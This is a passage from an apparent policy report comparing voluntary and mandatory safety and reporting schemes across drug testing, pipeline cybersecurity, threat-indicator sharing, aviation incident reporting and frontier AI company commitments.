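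FDA tried to fill this gap with its Pediatric Rule of 1998, which required companies to study many new medicines in children. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a doctors' group, challenged the rule with two free-market organisations, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had also opposed credits for early cuts in greenhouse gases. In October 2002 a federal court struck the rule down because Congress had not given FDA the power to issue it. Congress gave FDA that power in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of December 2003 and applied it to applications filed since April 1999, so a company that had ignored the old rule had only delayed the requirement.

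### What the reward and the mandate produced

Companies responded eagerly to the reward. By August 2010 they had sent FDA 610 study proposals, and 320 of the agency's 394 written requests followed such a proposal, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. FDA had extended exclusivity for 173 drugs by then, and the total reached 254 by 2023, according to *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports that companies ran more than 300 studies under the scheme between 1998 and May 2008, and that FDA changed 148 drug labels as a result.

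A direct comparison is possible for the period from September 2007 to June 2010, when both laws were in force. Companies completed 273 studies.

| Reason for the study | Studies completed |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 51 |
| Mandate only | 151 |
| Both | 71 |

The mandate applied to 222 of the studies, or 81 per cent, and the reward to 122, or 45 per cent. These shares do not show that the mandate is the stronger tool, because it applies automatically to a large class of new products, while the reward can attract only companies with enough protected sales to make it worthwhile. Companies had to do the 71 studies that fell under both, so it is unclear how many they would have done for the reward alone. The reward also began about six years before the 2003 law, so companies may already have tested many of their most valuable drugs by then.

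The reward also covers studies that the mandate does not. The mandate generally extends only to the disease for which the company is developing the drug in adults, according to *Reflections on the regulatory field covering the development of paediatric medicinal products*. A drug for a disease that children do not get could therefore escape it, even if the drug might treat something else in children. FDA can request a study of that other use under the reward. In 2017 Congress narrowed the gap by extending the mandate to adult cancer drugs that act on a target relevant to childhood cancers. Companies may also ask to postpone compulsory studies until after FDA has approved the drug for adults, and delays are common, according to *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research*.

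Little in this history suggests that companies refused the reward because they feared a mandate. FDA proposed compulsory testing in August 1997, three months before Congress created the reward, so companies knew what the agency wanted when they volunteered. A company that joined may have helped to show that trials in children were feasible, but it could hardly have prompted a demand that FDA had already made, and the reward far outweighed any increase in the odds of a mandate.

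Congress also kept the reward after it made testing compulsory, so a company can still earn the extra six months for a study that the mandate requires. In terms of the joining inequality, hardening removed the freedom to refuse but not the reward for taking part. Patients and insurers pay for this, because they are charged the brand-name price for six months longer.

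## Cybersecurity: pipeline reviews, threat sharing and incident disclosure

The FDA could offer a drug company six more months without competition in return for tests in children. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens airline passengers, had no such reward to offer when it asked pipeline companies to open their computer networks to review, though it did have the power to regulate them. A 2007 law told TSA to decide whether pipelines needed security regulations, but until May 2021 the agency relied on voluntary guidelines it had written with the industry's help.

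*Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in Stars and Stripes, reports that Jack Fox, who ran TSA's pipeline security programme from 2002 to 2016, thought the voluntary approach worked faster than regulation because he could get a company to change something with one phone call. Electric utilities were already upgrading their systems to meet federal rules. Tim Conway, a former utility director, recalled that pipeline companies were willing to improve their security but did not want similar rules.

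TSA reviewed pipeline companies' security policies and inspected the sites the companies considered critical. In December 2018 it added a cybersecurity review, in which officials visited an operator, looked for weaknesses in its networks and recommended improvements. An operator could decline the review or ignore the recommendations without penalty.

In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for GAO, Gordon (2021) reported that operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had told TSA they had no critical facilities. TSA relied on operators to identify the sites it should inspect, so an operator could avoid inspection by naming none. However, GAO found that TSA had not clearly defined a critical facility, so some of these answers may have been honest.

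TSA was also a weak partner. Its pipeline staff fell from 14 to one in a 2014 reorganisation, and it still had only six in 2020. For more than five years it did not track whether companies had followed the recommendations from its policy reviews. TSA officials told GAO they lacked the staff to do more reviews, so a low number of reviews does not show that companies were refusing them.

### Colonial's postponed review

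Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it discovered that criminals had encrypted its business computers, and it shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel.

TSA had been asking to review Colonial's security since March 2020. Watson Coleman (2021), who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for transport security, said in *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* that the agency had asked at least thirteen times, counting both physical and cybersecurity reviews, and that Colonial had sometimes not replied. Colonial's spokesman told the Post that TSA first approached the company about the cybersecurity review in 2020. In late March 2021 the two tentatively discussed a date in mid-May, about a week after the attack.

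Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told senators that the pandemic and a move to new offices had got in the way of the review, and that "it was a timing issue". He thought the review would probably not have found the old remote-access account that the attackers used, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He also described the review as similar to tests that Colonial already ran. The company said it had hired four independent firms over the previous four years to assess its cybersecurity.

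The pandemic does not fully explain the delay, because TSA carried out 23 cybersecurity reviews in the first five months of 2021. Watson Coleman said Colonial had even turned down a virtual review, according to CyberScoop, and told Blount that such a long delay amounted to declining. After the attack, Colonial agreed to a review in late July.

None of this shows that Colonial was afraid of later regulation. TSA had been able to regulate for years without doing so, and an ordinary review of one company would have given the agency little new reason to start. Colonial may have worried that reviewers would find embarrassing weaknesses, but it also had no strong reason to hurry, since it faced no penalty for waiting and believed that its own consultants were doing similar work. Blount told senators that regulation "can be healthy", but Colonial was already subject to compulsory rules by then,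 so his remark is weak evidence of what the company had thought a year earlier.

### Compulsory directives within weeks

TSA used its emergency powers three weeks after the attack. A directive that took effect on 28 May 2021 required operators of critical pipelines to report cybersecurity incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their defences with the voluntary guidelines. They had to report any gaps to the government by the end of June. A second directive, which took effect on 26 July, required specific protective measures, a recovery plan and a yearly review of network design.

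Companies that had accepted TSA's voluntary cybersecurity review now faced the same duties as Colonial, which had put its review off. In Dawson and Segerson's model, an industry can prevent a mandate if enough firms contribute and their combined effort is large enough. The pipeline companies could not rely on this, because one successful attack was enough to discredit the voluntary approach, however well the other companies had protected themselves. Accepting a review therefore barely changed the chance of a mandate (in the joining inequality, p1 was about equal to p0), unless the review prevented an attack like this one.

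TSA started from the voluntary guidelines when it wrote the first directive, but the attack prompted it to act. The threat of regulation had been too weak to get every important operator to take part.

The second directive also confirmed the worry that a uniform rule would suit some workplaces badly. Operators complained that it prescribed measures designed for office computers, and that some of these measures could disrupt the equipment that runs a pipeline. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the directive, which remained mandatory, to require results and let each operator propose how to achieve them. In November 2024 TSA proposed permanent regulations to replace the temporary directives.

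### Sending an indicator

Companies can also warn one another, and the government, about attacks in progress. Suppose a bank finds a malicious program that sends stolen data to a particular internet address. The address and the program's digital fingerprint are *cyber threat indicators*, technical details that help others recognise the same attack. If the bank shares them quickly, a hospital can block the address before the attackers reach its network.

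The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection for sharing cyber threat indicators. Before a company sends an indicator, it must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It can then send the indicator by web form, email or a direct link between computers. The main federal channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The system checks again for personal information, hides the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to reveal it, and passes the indicator to other participants. Lawyers call the law "CISA 2015", but this is unrelated to the agency's name.

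The Act protects companies from liability for sharing indicators if they follow its procedures. Companies can exchange indicators with each other without breaking antitrust law, and the public cannot obtain indicators held by the government through freedom of information requests. A company that shares a privileged document, such as a lawyer's report on an attack, can still keep it out of court.

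The Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using an indicator sent under it to regulate the sender's lawful activities or to take enforcement action over them. But regulators responsible for cybersecurity may use indicators to inform new regulations or the way they apply existing ones. For example, if thirty water utilities report that attackers got in through the same outdated remote-access program, a regulator may not use a utility's report to penalise it for lawfully using the program. The regulator could, however, use all thirty reports to justify a rule that makes every utility replace the program.

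Like FDA's promise about genomic data, the limit does not protect the sender from stricter rules for its whole industry, but Congress wrote the limit into law. The exception probably deters few senders, because one company's indicators rarely decide whether regulators write a rule. A company that operates one of only a few systems of its kind has more reason to worry, because officials may learn most of what they know about such systems from its reports.

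The Act also states that it does not allow the federal government to require companies to share information. This is in effect a no-mandate clause, but Congress still passed a separate law in 2022 that requires companies to report attacks.

### How many organisations shared

Companies had asked for legal protection, and Congress passed the Act after discussing the need with them, according to the Congressional Research Service. If fear of lawsuits or regulators had been the main obstacle, many companies should have joined once the Act removed much of that fear.

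The automated system has never attracted a large share of American companies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent over the same period.

FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that use of the service had reached its lowest level since 2017. The inspector general blamed the fall in participants mainly on CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep organisations. Much of the fall in indicators came from one federal agency that stopped sharing because of security concerns.

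Some companies may have shared less between 2020 and 2022 because they feared regulation. The Colonial attack made compulsory reporting much more likely, and Congress passed a law requiring it in March 2022. The inspector general's figures do not separate companies that feared new rules from those that lost interest. Fear of regulation does not explain why the agency stopped sharing, since it was part of the government and had no reason to fear rules for private companies. The use limit also stayed the same throughout.

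The system was not very useful, which is a better reason to lose interest in it. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reports that participation rose in 2019 and 2020, but that the inspector general found the information was not always good enough to help organisations identify and stop attacks. An internet address is hard to act on without an explanation of what the attackers did there. Companies that send indicators without context may be hiding something, or they may be sending whatever their software produces automatically.

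These figures cover only the government's automated channel. Companies also share warnings through industry groups and security firms, and the Act protects that sharing too. The Act may therefore have encouraged much more sharing than the count of 135 participants reflects, though federal officials would see the additional sharing less easily.

### A protection that keeps expiring

The Act was in force on 8 December 2026, but only under a temporary extension due to end on 11 December. It had lapsed on its original expiry date, 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November through 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). A law signed on 3 February 2026 extended it to the end of September, with retroactive effect (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Another temporary measure moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta,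 *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). House leaders released a spending bill on 8 December that would extend the Act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal lasting several years. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for the law, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute in Congress is not mainly about whether companies need the protection.

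*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's liability protections through 2035. Their repeated requests for this specific protection are useful evidence of what worries them. However, they would lose little by asking, and the protection covers lawsuits by customers or competitors as well as government action.

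It would be hard to learn much from the autumn 2025 lapse about what happens to sharing when a use limit expires on a fixed date. All the protections lapsed at once, so we could not tell which of them caused a fall in sharing. The federal government was also shut down for most of the six weeks, and many CISA employees were not working. Companies could hope that Congress would restore the protections retroactively, as it later did. The Congressional Research Service warned that sharing between companies might collapse without the Act, but it was predicting the effects of a longer gap.

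Repeated short extensions also make the promise of protection less valuable. A company has to spend money to connect its systems, train staff and agree procedures with its lawyers, and it may not bother if the protection could lapse in three months. After the first extension, the law firm advised preparing for another lapse and reconsidering how to share information. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had not finalised its own plans for the automated system beyond the Act's expiry.

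### From voluntary to compulsory incident reports

Incident reports describe what happened to a particular company, unlike indicators, which describe an attacker's tools. For years companies could choose whether to send incident reports to CISA, but the Colonial attack made this voluntary approach harder to defend. Colonial called the FBI within hours, and the FBI brought in CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators that he did not think the company would otherwise have contacted his agency. Blount said that it would have. According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021), the episode revived a debate in both houses of Congress about compulsory notification.

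Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the Act to concerns after the attacks on Colonial and SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to enter government and corporate networks. Organisations covered by the Act, in sectors such as energy, water, health care and finance, will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

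These duties do not yet apply, because CISA must first finalise a rule defining who must report and what counts as a substantial incident. It proposed the rule in April 2024, estimating that more than 316,000 organisations would have to comply, and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. Many commenters had asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the paperwork and match other agencies' reporting rules. CISA held further public meetings in June 2026, which *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes as a possible guide to changes in the final text. The agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026.

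More than four and a half years after Congress decided to make incident reporting compulsory, the rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Companies can report voluntarily, and CISA released a more detailed form for them on 9 November.

Congress kept a limit on how regulators can use reports in the compulsory scheme. They generally may not use information obtained solely through a company's report to take action against that company, although, as under the 2015 Act, the reports can inform new cybersecurity rules. The same protection covers companies that report voluntarily. If a company fails to report, CISA can request the information and then subpoena it. Subpoenaed information can go to prosecutors and regulators, so a company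 that waits for a subpoena gives up much of its protection.

This gives companies a stronger reason to report than a duty alone would. Suppose an incident report reveals a failing that could bring a $2 million penalty. If the company reports on time, the regulator cannot base the penalty on the report alone. If it doesn't report and CISA learns of the attack from a newspaper, the company may have to supply the same facts without that protection. EPA's 1991 safe harbour for overdue chemical studies worked in much the same way, and companies that came forward faced a lower cost.

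The slow move to compulsory reporting does not show whether the coming mandate has discouraged voluntary reports. Congress has already decided to require reporting, so a company hit by ransomware today cannot affect that decision. The company might worry that its report will encourage CISA to choose a broader definition, but one report among many thousands would give CISA little reason to do so. Legal costs, embarrassment and the work of restoring its systems are more immediate reasons to stay quiet. Blount told senators that a company under attack is short of time, and that he had valued having one central contact in the government.

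### Telling investors

Reports to CISA are confidential, but shareholders also want to know when a company has suffered a serious attack. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees what publicly traded companies tell investors. In October 2011 its staff published guidance explaining that companies might have to disclose cybersecurity risks and incidents under existing American law, which already forbade them to mislead investors about *material* matters. A matter is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Each company still had to judge for itself whether an attack was material.

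In February 2018 the SEC's commissioners issued stronger guidance of their own. They asked companies to avoid generic warnings, give specific information and stop insiders from trading shares before the public learned of an attack. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding it was material. The US attorney general could delay disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. Companies also had to describe each year how they managed cybersecurity risks.

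Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, studied disclosure when companies had only guidance to follow. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month after a disclosed attack was discovered, and by about 3.6 per cent after a withheld one. They concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, and estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already saw about a 40 per cent chance that one had happened.

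A company did not need to fear a later rule to stay silent about an attack. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has suffered an attack that would cut its share price by 3.6 per cent if investors knew about it. Disclosure would cost shareholders $360 million. If the attack has a one in four chance of becoming public anyway, the expected loss from silence is $90 million, before any lawsuits or penalties. This excludes any further fall in the share price if investors are angry about the concealment, but that fall would have to be large to close the gap.

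Yahoo's case fits this explanation. Its security staff learned in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company did not tell investors until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Verizon then cut the price by $350 million. In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million for misleading investors. The large sum Yahoo was likely to lose in the sale was a much more pressing reason for silence than a disclosure rule the SEC had not yet proposed.

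Companies had another good reason to say little, because details of a weakness might help other hackers. The 2011 guidance did not ask for information that would give attackers a road map. Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018) found in *Trade Secrets and Cyber Security Breaches* that companies whose annual reports mentioned trade secrets were more likely to suffer a breach later. The reports may have attracted hackers, or hackers may have targeted companies whose valuable secrets they had learned about in other ways.

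Fear of a rule would have been a weak motive for most companies. Thousands of companies file reports with the SEC, so one company's disclosure could hardly have changed the chance that the SEC would act. Disclosure did not prevent the rule, which the SEC adopted partly because companies were disclosing too little and too inconsistently.

Once the rule was in force, some companies disclosed more than it required. The rule had added a heading for material incidents to an existing SEC form. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise used that heading to report attacks that they said had not materially affected their operations. In May the SEC's staff asked companies to report incidents like these under a different heading, so that investors could recognise the material ones. The early filings could mean that companies had been less worried about a rule than about disclosing attacks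 when their competitors did not. They could also mean that lawyers preferred reporting too much to risking a penalty for reporting too late.

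## Aviation: a reporting scheme that stayed voluntary

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the agency that licenses pilots and airlines and can fine or ground them. A company that reports a cyberattack to CISA or the SEC, by contrast, is reporting to an agency that also writes rules for it. Reporting to NASA has stayed voluntary.

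The scheme grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia. A United Airlines crew had run into similar trouble that October and told their company, but there was no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). The FAA began inviting safety reports in spring 1975. It soon recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the scheme (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). That August it agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened the following April.

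### How NASA handles a report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else who notices a hazard can file a report. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to 12,000 feet instead of 11,000. The pilot describes the mistake on a NASA form and writes their name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days. If the report reveals a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without naming the pilot.

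An analyst may call the pilot for more detail. NASA then sends the strip back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report. NASA adds some of the anonymous accounts to a public database. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for identities, and a regulation bars the agency from using the reports to punish anyone. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

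FAA may still hear of the wrong altitude from another source, such as a controller. It can then formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
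- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

The returned strip is the proof. This safe harbour gives pilots a reason to report even mistakes that FAA is likely to discover anyway.

The promise does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and sends reports of crimes to FAA and the Justice Department. Both kinds of report go with the names attached. FAA can therefore investigate a crash without breaking its promise.

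The FAA did not promise to keep the reports out of future rules, and it uses them to plan changes to the aviation system. The use limits for genomic data and cyber threat indicators also did not rule out use in future rules. The lack of such a promise matters little to a pilot, who files one report among many thousands and would seldom bear the cost of a new rule. The scheme addresses the fear of punishment, so its success is weak evidence about whether companies fear later regulation.

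### Two million reports

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, or 106,087 in the year, and had received more than two million since 1976, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. The annual number rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 107,879 in 2019, then fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

Trust in NASA does not explain all of the growth, because airlines can now forward copies of reports that employees make to internal schemes. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a sharp rise in reports from air traffic controllers after they got their own reporting programme. The totals also cannot be used to separate the effect of the safe harbour from that of the independent custodian, since the FAA introduced both at about the same time.

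NASA has had trouble keeping up with the reports. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. Analysts read every report but fully processed only about 20 per cent.

### Flight recorders and the airlines' three fears

Airlines can also learn from flights on which nobody noticed a mistake. In a flight data programme (Flight Operational Quality Assurance), a recorder on the aircraft stores up to several hundred measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine temperature. The airline collects the data every few days, and software checks them for 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as descending too fast. A team of mostly pilots, many of them union representatives, investigates the events and recommends changes. One airline found unusually steep descents at a particular runway and concluded that air traffic control was keeping aircraft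 too high. It told the FAA, and the approach changed.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997) counted about 33 foreign airlines with programmes to analyse flight data but only four American ones: United, US Airways, Continental and Alaska. British Airways had begun its analysis in 1962. Cost does not explain why large American airlines held back. FAA's contractor estimated that a programme covering 50 aircraft would cost about $759,000 a year and save $1.65 million, mostly on fuel and engine maintenance. But for 15 aircraft the net saving would be only $11,800, because most of the cost was staff.

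GAO interviewed the ten largest American passenger airlines and the four unions that represented their pilots. All of them agreed that the government had to settle how it would protect the data. They feared that FAA might use the data to punish airlines or pilots, that journalists might obtain data held by FAA through freedom of information requests, and that crash victims might obtain the data in a lawsuit. Pilots also worried that their employers might use the data to punish them.

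In February 1995 the head of FAA promised in a letter not to use the data for enforcement, but more than two years later the agency had still not issued a regulation to that effect. GAO found that the delay was hampering agreements between airlines and pilots' unions. One difficulty was that FAA's lawyers thought the agency could not legally promise to ignore data showing that an aircraft was unsafe or a pilot unqualified.

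Courts differed on how far to protect airlines' safety records in crash lawsuits. After a USAir crash at Charlotte in 1994, a federal court ordered the airline to hand over internal safety documents, though it barred the victims' lawyers from using them outside the case. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, another court protected pilots' voluntary reports unless the victims could show a strong need for them.

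FAA could have required flight data programmes, but the manager of its demonstration project told GAO that a mandate would stifle innovation, meet strong resistance and probably produce minimal compliance. The airlines' reported objections were about what might happen to their data, and GAO did not list fear of a later mandate among them.

### The two rules of 2001

The FAA first dealt with the public release of safety information. In 1996, Congress had given it the power to withhold volunteered information if releasing it would discourage people from sending more. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), a rule issued that June, set out how the agency would use this power. Until then, airlines had refused to let officials take flight data out of airline offices. The FAA formally applied the protection to flight data only in an order of April 2003.

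Some commenters on the June rule thought FAA should require the information. The agency answered that companies under a reporting mandate tend to report "exactly what is required and nothing more". FAA had an interest in defending its own policy, but few regulators have said so plainly that making a voluntary scheme mandatory could reduce the information they receive.

The second rule, FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), limited the agency's use of programme data in enforcement. Airlines and pilots' groups had told FAA that they would leave the programmes without such a rule. FAA first proposed to bar only punitive uses of the data and to keep the right to use them in what it called remedial enforcement. Most commenters rejected this, pointing out that Congress had asked for protection against all enforcement except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts, and FAA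 accepted their objection.

To qualify for the protection, an airline must get FAA's approval for its plan, tell the agency what it does to correct problems, and supply summary statistics. FAA can withdraw approval if an airline fails to fix a hazard. It can also send inspectors wherever the statistics suggest a problem and act on what they find.

The FAA said openly that the statistics would help it write new rules. Its account of the comments records no objection to that use, although the airlines and unions had argued hard over enforcement. The closest concern to a fear of later regulation was that the FAA would eventually dictate which data airlines collected. The FAA replied that it did not intend to.

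### Participation after the rules

| Date | Operators with flight data programmes |
|---|---|
| December 1997 | 4 |
| October 2001, before the enforcement rule took effect | 12 |
| January 2011 | 33 of 94 airlines |
| January 2026 | 57 |

The 2026 figure, from the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), is not strictly comparable with the others, because the FAA now counts more kinds of operator. The programme is still voluntary.

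Participation tripled before the enforcement rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain all of the growth. Airlines already had FAA's letter, and after April 2000 they knew Congress had ordered the agency to write the rule. FAA had also bought recorders for 15 aircraft at each of three airlines. New aircraft increasingly came with the equipment built in, which made joining cheaper every year. From 2005, international standards called for operators of some large aircraft to analyze flight data without punitive use, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). American airlines may have joined partly to keep up with foreign ones.

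The reasons airlines gave for staying out are better evidence that the protections worked. FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) lists 76 answers from airlines without a flight data programme. The most common were that the airline was too small or short of resources (17), that a programme cost too much (14) and that its aircraft were too old or lacked the equipment (14). None mentioned data protection, which had been the main obstacle for the large airlines in 1997. By 2011, all ten airlines GAO had interviewed either had a programme or had merged into an airline that did.

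Small airlines gave most of the 2011 answers, so the two surveys do not follow the same companies over time. The rules also left the fear of lawsuits largely unresolved, because they did not protect data that an airline held itself. Three airlines still named legal liability as a drawback, but they had joined anyway. The evidence suggests that the 2001 rules kept the large airlines in and made it easier for others to join, while cost determined which of the smaller ones did.

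The FAA's survey also covered three other voluntary programmes, including one for employees' reports and one that put observers in cockpits. No airline said it had stayed out of any of them because it might become compulsory. The airlines were answering their own regulator, so they may have been tactful, though one admitted to extreme distrust of government or management.

### The part that became compulsory

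Congress asked for that survey in a 2010 law, which also told the FAA to make airlines run safety management systems. These are formal processes in which an airline looks for hazards, judges how serious they are, acts on them and checks whether the action worked. The FAA issued the rule in January 2015 and gave airlines until 2018 to comply. In 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers.

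The mandate requires airlines to have a process for finding hazards, but not to send FAA their flight data. Airlines must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards. A 2012 law exempts safety information that airlines volunteer to FAA, including information from their safety management systems, from freedom of information requests. Several airlines told FAA in 2011 that their voluntary programmes were a foundation for the new system.

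FAA also gets voluntary data through another custodian, the non-profit research organisation MITRE. In a sharing programme that began in the 2000s, MITRE analyses data from many airlines under agreements that restrict who can see the data. According to FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 filing, operators that account for 99 per cent of flights in US airspace now contribute. That is far higher participation than TSA or CISA achieved with voluntary cybersecurity schemes.

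### Why aviation may be a special case

Airlines share an interest in avoiding crashes, because one airline's crash can frighten every airline's passengers. This interest made a scheme worth joining, but it did not overcome the fear of punishment or exposure. American airlines already had it in 1997, when only four of them analysed flight data, compared with dozens of foreign airlines.

Airlines also already had a powerful regulator. Joining a flight data programme could not lead to licensing, because airlines needed a licence to fly anyway. In the joining inequality, the chance of a mandate and its extra cost were much the same whether or not an airline joined. A nanomaterial maker that joined EPA's programme had more freedom to lose. An established regulator is not enough by itself to get firms to volunteer, since drug companies have one too and few of them volunteered genomic data. A regulator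 that can ground an airline or block a drug also gives companies more reason to worry about how it will use their data, so its promises matter more.

The third difference is that small incidents are common in aviation and usually harm nobody. A pilot who reports a wrong altitude admits to something that happens often, and analysts can find patterns across thousands of such reports. NASA has run a similar reporting scheme for American railways, another industry with an established regulator and many small errors. A company reporting a rare and serious failure would have more to lose, and its identity would be harder to hide.

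Removing names protects people only if the remaining details could fit many others. Two airlines told the FAA in 2011 that it was hard to keep employees' reports anonymous in a small company. Proposals to copy NASA's role for AI face the same difficulty, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and a description of an unusual incident could identify one.

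## Frontier AI in the United States: from the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

When American AI companies made their first safety promises to the government in July 2023, there were only a few of them and they had no regulator of their own. Any fear of later rules should therefore be easier to see among them than among the airlines that shared their flight data, which already answered to a regulator that could ground them.

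### The pledges and the first compulsory reports

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made eight promises. They said they would test their models and publish more about them, share information, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to study risks to society and to support work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

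*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The text they signed therefore treated regulation as the likely next step.

Part of the 2023 pledges soon became compulsory. On 30 October 2023, about 100 days after the first signing, President Biden issued an order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies training the largest models had to tell the government about their training, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests.

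Companies kept joining voluntary schemes after this. Apple signed the pledges almost nine months later. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, examine their models. But this is only modest evidence that fear of later regulation doesn't keep firms out, because the reporting duty applied to any company that trained a large enough model, and a company could not avoid it by refusing to join a scheme.

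President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Nobody withdrew the voluntary pledges, so they outlasted the compulsory reports.

### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the pledges. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats to its model weights. The researchers looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if a company's own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

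The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple met four, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average score for this promise as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements. Every company published something about what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

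A company that feared later rules might sign and then do as little as possible, which would fit the low score for sharing information with the government. But the White House had set up no way to check whether companies kept their word, and Wang and colleagues found much of the wording too vague to judge. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so promises about model weights barely applied to them. A company may also have good security but prefer not to publish details that could help thieves.

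The pattern across companies also does not suggest fear of later regulation. Companies at the frontier had the most to lose from a law, yet the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. However, large developers may publish more documents of every kind, which would raise their scores whatever they thought about regulation.

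### Testing agreements and the Mythos model

Under the 2024 agreements, government testers could examine major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for publishing the results, and some frontier companies had no agreement. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. In early 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier developers for testing before release, as Frazier and Rozenshtein describe. Developers therefore volunteered for testing both while Biden's reporting order was in force and after Trump revoked it.

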